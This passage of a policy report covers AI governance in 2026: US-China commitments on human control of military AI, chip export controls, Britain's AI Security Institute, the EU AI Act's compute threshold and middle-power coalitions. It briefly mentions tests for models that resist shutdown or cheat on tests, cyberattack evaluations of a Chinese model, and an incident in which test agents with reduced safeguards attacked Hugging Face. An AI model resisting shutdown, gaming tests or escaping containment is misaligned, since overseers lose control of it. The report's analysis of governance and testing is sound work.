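The two governments now test for different things. The NSA runs classified cyber tests, while Chinese regulators look largely at a chatbot's influence on opinion. American officials could share little about the NSA's tests, because they are classified and because a detailed hacking test would show China what American models can do. Methods for detecting whether a model resists shutdown or cheats on tests might be easier to share, because neither government gains from a system that disobeys it.

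### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

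The Chinese account is more general. China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. The same day, however, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin adopted a written four-point declaration on strategic stability, international security, oil products and reform of the United Nations, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

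The agreement also doesn't define "involved", which might mean approving a whole operation in advance or confirming each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who accepts hundreds of recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but isn't really making it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

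In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covered less than the 2026 agreement but was clearer. Firing a nuclear weapon is a distinct decision that leaders already reserve for themselves, whereas a major operation involves thousands of decisions, many of which armed forces want to speed up. The 2026 agreement would therefore restrict more than the 2024 commitment if both countries defined it strictly, but it may restrict almost nothing without a definition.

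Neither promise concerns training, so a country could keep both while building a system that its engineers cannot control. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, raised this danger three days after the Shenzhen meeting. In an essay that VOA quotes, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

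### "Minimum guardrails"

Much of the coverage of Shenzhen concerned a looser remark by Trump. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece and the Romanian report both credit Reuters for these remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a news aggregator story, uses the exact phrase "minimum guardrails" and says the leaders agreed to establish them. That is a stronger claim than Trump's remark to NBC, since thinking guardrails are good does not commit either leader to establishing them.

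Trump made a firmer promise at the White House the following day, saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would take place.

The day before, in a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also promised not to allow such regulation.

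The speech and the promise do not necessarily conflict. Trump may object to international bodies while accepting an arrangement between "the two of us", as he put it. But a limit on training would control the technology no matter who set the limit, so, given his speech, "guardrails" probably does not mean a cap. Shared rules on hacking or on access to biological information would fit both statements better.

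### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Type | Public basis | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Communication | Statements by both governments | None |
| Exchange of testing methods, expected from November | Testing | Bessent's speech | None |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November | Use | Bessent's interview; China refers to human control in general | None |
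| "Joint guardrails", November | Undefined | Trump's remarks | Unknown |

Only one measure that autumn affected training, and the United States took it unilaterally. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. According to the White House, the developer of Kimi K3 had rented such chips.

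The rule makes large training runs slower or more expensive for Chinese developers. It is weaker than a cap because it sets no fixed limit on the number of operations, and a developer with enough time or Chinese chips can still complete such a run. It also does not bind American developers.

How long the rule matters will probably depend on China's own chip industry. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. He thought they were many years behind. Trump wanted to sell China only "older chips" and said he could accept selling none, but he also said China would make whatever America refused to sell.

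Bessent said this competition does not affect the military promise. That is plausible, since the promise in its present form requires neither country to give up much. A limit on training would require major sacrifices from both, and a new export control three days before a summit will do little to persuade Chinese officials that an American proposal for a cap is not meant to keep China behind.

### Why training stayed off the agenda

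One explanation is distrust. The methods for checking a cap are either incomplete or intrusive, and intrusive ones are hard to imagine while relations are this poor. On 30 November, three US agencies warned American companies that new Chinese regulations exposed them to prosecution, asset confiscation and exit bans, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*. Sky News Arabia reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. The dispute is a bad sign for any inspection regime, because foreign inspectors would have to travel freely and examine valuable computers.

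Distrust cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of a limit on training. There is no public sign that either government proposed one and then withdrew it because nobody could verify it. Both governments also accepted a promise about human involvement in military operations, which is harder to check than the size of a data centre because satellites cannot show whether an officer considered a decision before acting. Difficult verification evidently does not stop them from making promises that require little of them.

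There is stronger and more direct evidence that the Trump administration thinks it gains by continuing than that Beijing does. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to maintain their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September, Trump gave leadership in AI as a reason to avoid new guardrails. He also claimed that Beijing wanted to leave AI where it was. China's effort to build its own chips fits that claim, but a country under export controls would want its own chips even if it were willing to accept a mutual cap.

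A government's belief in the benefits of continuing AI development can also change. Trump wanted no new guardrails in September but announced joint ones with Beijing in November. WGCU reports that growing technology outages in the United States had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If events at home moved him that far in two months, a worse accident might move him further. Doubts about verification would then become the main obstacle, since both governments would want a limit but neither could yet check whether the other was complying.

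Others think small agreements have to come first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about trade in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). He said the two countries might build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as agriculture.

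The original hotline gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain that August. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for years, and the hotline did not solve the problem of verification. Negotiators reached a deal by leaving out underground explosions, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and banning only the tests each country could monitor for itself.

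Washington and Beijing have not publicly begun comparable work on AI training. In the two years since the Biden-Xi statement, their focus has widened from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. This is progress on how AI is used, but it does not bring a cap on training any closer. The proposed exchange on testing is the most promising of the small steps because its results could help define a cap.

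Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trade may take up most of it because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Even so, they could make the incident channel usable with little effort by naming the offices that will answer an alert and listing the incidents that require one.

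## Britain, the European Union and middle powers

Trump and Xi can choose whether to discuss a limit on training, but most other governments have no frontier developers to limit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) quotes CNAS figures according to which the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models. Other governments can test foreign models, regulate their sale and prepare to lose access to them. Whether they can also influence how those models are trained depends on what they can withhold.

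### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. The institute would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech.

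Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described existing priorities. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The announcement mentions only assessing risks, which is a different task, although the same expertise could be used for both.

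The institute's remit still included loss of control. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their weights were public. British ministers were thus treating loss of control as a security question about 20 months before Trump's Super Intelligence Force commissioned its study.

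### A strategy for a country that cannot lead

The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (June 2025) warns that the frontrunners in technology could become predominant, especially if they are the first to adopt "transformative AI". American officials conclude from this prospect that their country must lead, while British ministers accept that complete independence in AI will not always be possible. The ministers want a baseline of national capability, plus "asymmetric" strengths that make Britain valuable to its allies. They call AISI a "central plank" of this approach.

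Defence planners treat AI mainly as equipment. The Strategic Defence Review, also from June 2025, proposed a Digital Targeting Web, which the security strategy describes as using AI and software to connect weapons and speed up battlefield decisions. The Ministry of Defence will spend at least a tenth of its equipment budget on novel technologies. Neither the review nor the security strategy caps AI training.

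A British cap would restrain little at present. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Isambard-AI, the country's leading public supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Five megawatts could power about 7,100 of the 700-watt chips assumed earlier, which would take 40 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than a year to perform 10^26. Google DeepMind was founded in London but belongs to an American company.

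### What the institute can compel

AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about an incident or be able to act if it disagrees with a company's safety assessment.

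The American government can also stop this cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from examining frontier models. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) carries the British government's statement that this followed work with developers and the American government.

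The institute has real expertise. In July, it and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed an average of 17 of an attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, testers no longer need the developer's permission, but by then they cannot prevent the release.

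The British government announced another £120 million for AISI in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more testing but cannot secure access to a model that its developer or the US government withholds.

### Two proposals for British law

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. The nearest measure is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, some members of the House of Lords wanted much more, including statutory powers for AISI and a single regulator for cyber resilience, an idea the government rejected. Others asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

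The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, demand tests and punish refusal. Miller, in *Cyber security*, argues that the clause is too weak because it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent but leaves reports of near misses voluntary. His company monitors agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says secondary legislation and consultation will follow, and much will depend on them. On both Smith's and Miller's readings, the clause covers inspection and incidents but does not cap training.

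MPs debated the bill in late November, shortly after the Commons committee asked for a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would give the regulator technical evidence but remain separate from it. This should help AISI keep the cooperation of developers, who may show more to scientists than to officials who can punish them. But developers may become more guarded once they see the regulator acting on AISI's findings.

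A power to pause training would be the strongest limit in any British proposal, but it would reach few of the training runs that matter. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a finished model off the British market much more easily than it could stop a training run abroad.

### The European Union's compute threshold

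The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk, specific to the most capable models, of serious effects on the European market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

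A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute used, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as risky. The developer of a designated model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
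- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

None of these duties sets a maximum size for a training run. Belfield put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model from 2023 was already over the 10^25 threshold. He thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. A developer could complete a run of that size, 20,000 times the threshold, and sell the model in Europe as long as the developer met these duties. Biden's order required reports above a higher threshold. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the same 10^25 figure to halt training, and the MIRI draft would ban most runs above 10^24 FLOP.

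The EU's AI Act applies the approach of product safety law to AI. European regulators have long required manufacturers to show that toys or machines are safe before selling them, and have withdrawn products that are not. The Act's main legal basis is the Union's power to regulate the internal market. It treats the danger as a hazardous product, whoever made it, so the case for its rules does not depend on a hostile state. The Code of Practice, which developers can use to show compliance, includes loss of control among the risks they must assess.

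Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with powers that go well beyond AISI's. It can demand documents and access to a model, including the source code if necessary, and evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

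The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly through access to the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into service. A company that trained a system in the United States and used it only to design the next one could therefore largely avoid the Act, even though many advocates of a limit fear this use of AI most. The Commission may learn of some large training runs before they end through the Act's notification duty, but only if the developer intends to enter the European market.

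The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Union's treaties leave national security to member states. It has no "separate controls" for such uses, although Woodward and Rogoyski say it does. A commercial model is not exempt just because an army also buys it. European law could not provide the military inspections that a verified cap would need, since the Act doesn't cover systems built only for an army.

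### Securing access instead of limiting training

In a draft paper from August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski start from the opposite fear, that foreign models will become unavailable. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July.

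If defenders need frontier AI to protect hospitals and power grids, a decision that cuts off their access is a security threat, even when an ally makes it. But few countries can realistically match the frontier themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars each by 2027. They recommend "inference sovereignty", which means running existing models on computers within the country, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments would store the weights of open models as a fallback and negotiate guarantees of access to closed ones.

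This strategy is sensible for a country worried about a sudden cutoff, and it adds no competitor to the frontier race. It also makes some forms of restraint harder. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards before developers irreversibly release a model's weights, while Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to keep copies that nobody can withdraw. If such a model later proved dangerous, every government that had followed their advice would still have a copy.

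They are also less worried than the committee about loss of control. In their view, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and calling the agents "rogue" hides those mistakes. They are right about who was responsible, but they also explain that a system will reach its objective by routes its operator never considered. That gives a government reason to care about how capable the next system is, as well as how well it is contained.

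### A coalition against superintelligence

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers use other countries' dependence on them. They would agree not to build superintelligence, accept verification, and press other countries to join. The coalition could start without the United States or China. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of their AI services, and would jointly escalate to sanctions and economic isolation if an outsider crossed agreed red lines. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

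The argument is that a middle power loses whichever way the race ends. If nobody can control superintelligence, it suffers with everyone else. If one country can, the middle power must hope that country respects its sovereignty. It therefore has less to give up than the leaders do. Acting together matters because the United States could easily punish one small country but would find it harder to punish twenty.

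Middle powers have the most to withhold in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. If both stopped supplying countries outside a coalition, the growth of computing power would slow sharply. But existing data centres would keep running, and developers would keep finding ways to train better models on the same chips. Very few governments control these supplies, and they are not free of American influence. Taiwan relies on American support against China, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over their export. A coalition without Taiwan and the Netherlands would have little hardware to withhold.

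**Markets.** Suppose a developer's new model would multiply its revenue by *g*, and that a coalition accounting for a share *m* of its sales would shut it out completely if it trained the model. The threat outweighs the gain only when

*m* > 1 − 1/*g*.

If the model would raise the developer's revenue by a quarter, the coalition must account for more than 20 percent of its sales to deter training, and if the model would double revenue, more than half. A coalition with a large market can therefore persuade a developer to run safety tests and report incidents, which costs relatively little, far more easily than it can persuade one not to train a model. A government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance may not care about lost sales at all.

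Developers can also respond by delaying or withholding models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act probably explains only part of the European figure. But judging by these figures, a coalition that demanded much more would probably have to go without some models, which is the outcome Woodward and Rogoyski want to avoid.

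Middle powers can use diplomacy to set an agenda even when they cannot enforce it. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Commons committee is gathering evidence on how it could use the year to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. As G20 members, the United States and China could block anything they disliked. G20 members also favoured existing sectoral rules in September.

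Britain might achieve more by working on verification. Narayan has suggested using the country's experience in semiconductor design to develop ways of checking AI systems. So few people do this work that even a modest British programme could make a difference. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust a verification device that the other designed alone. China might also distrust a British one, because AISI works closely with CAISI, but it would be more likely to trust an open design that its engineers could inspect and try to break.
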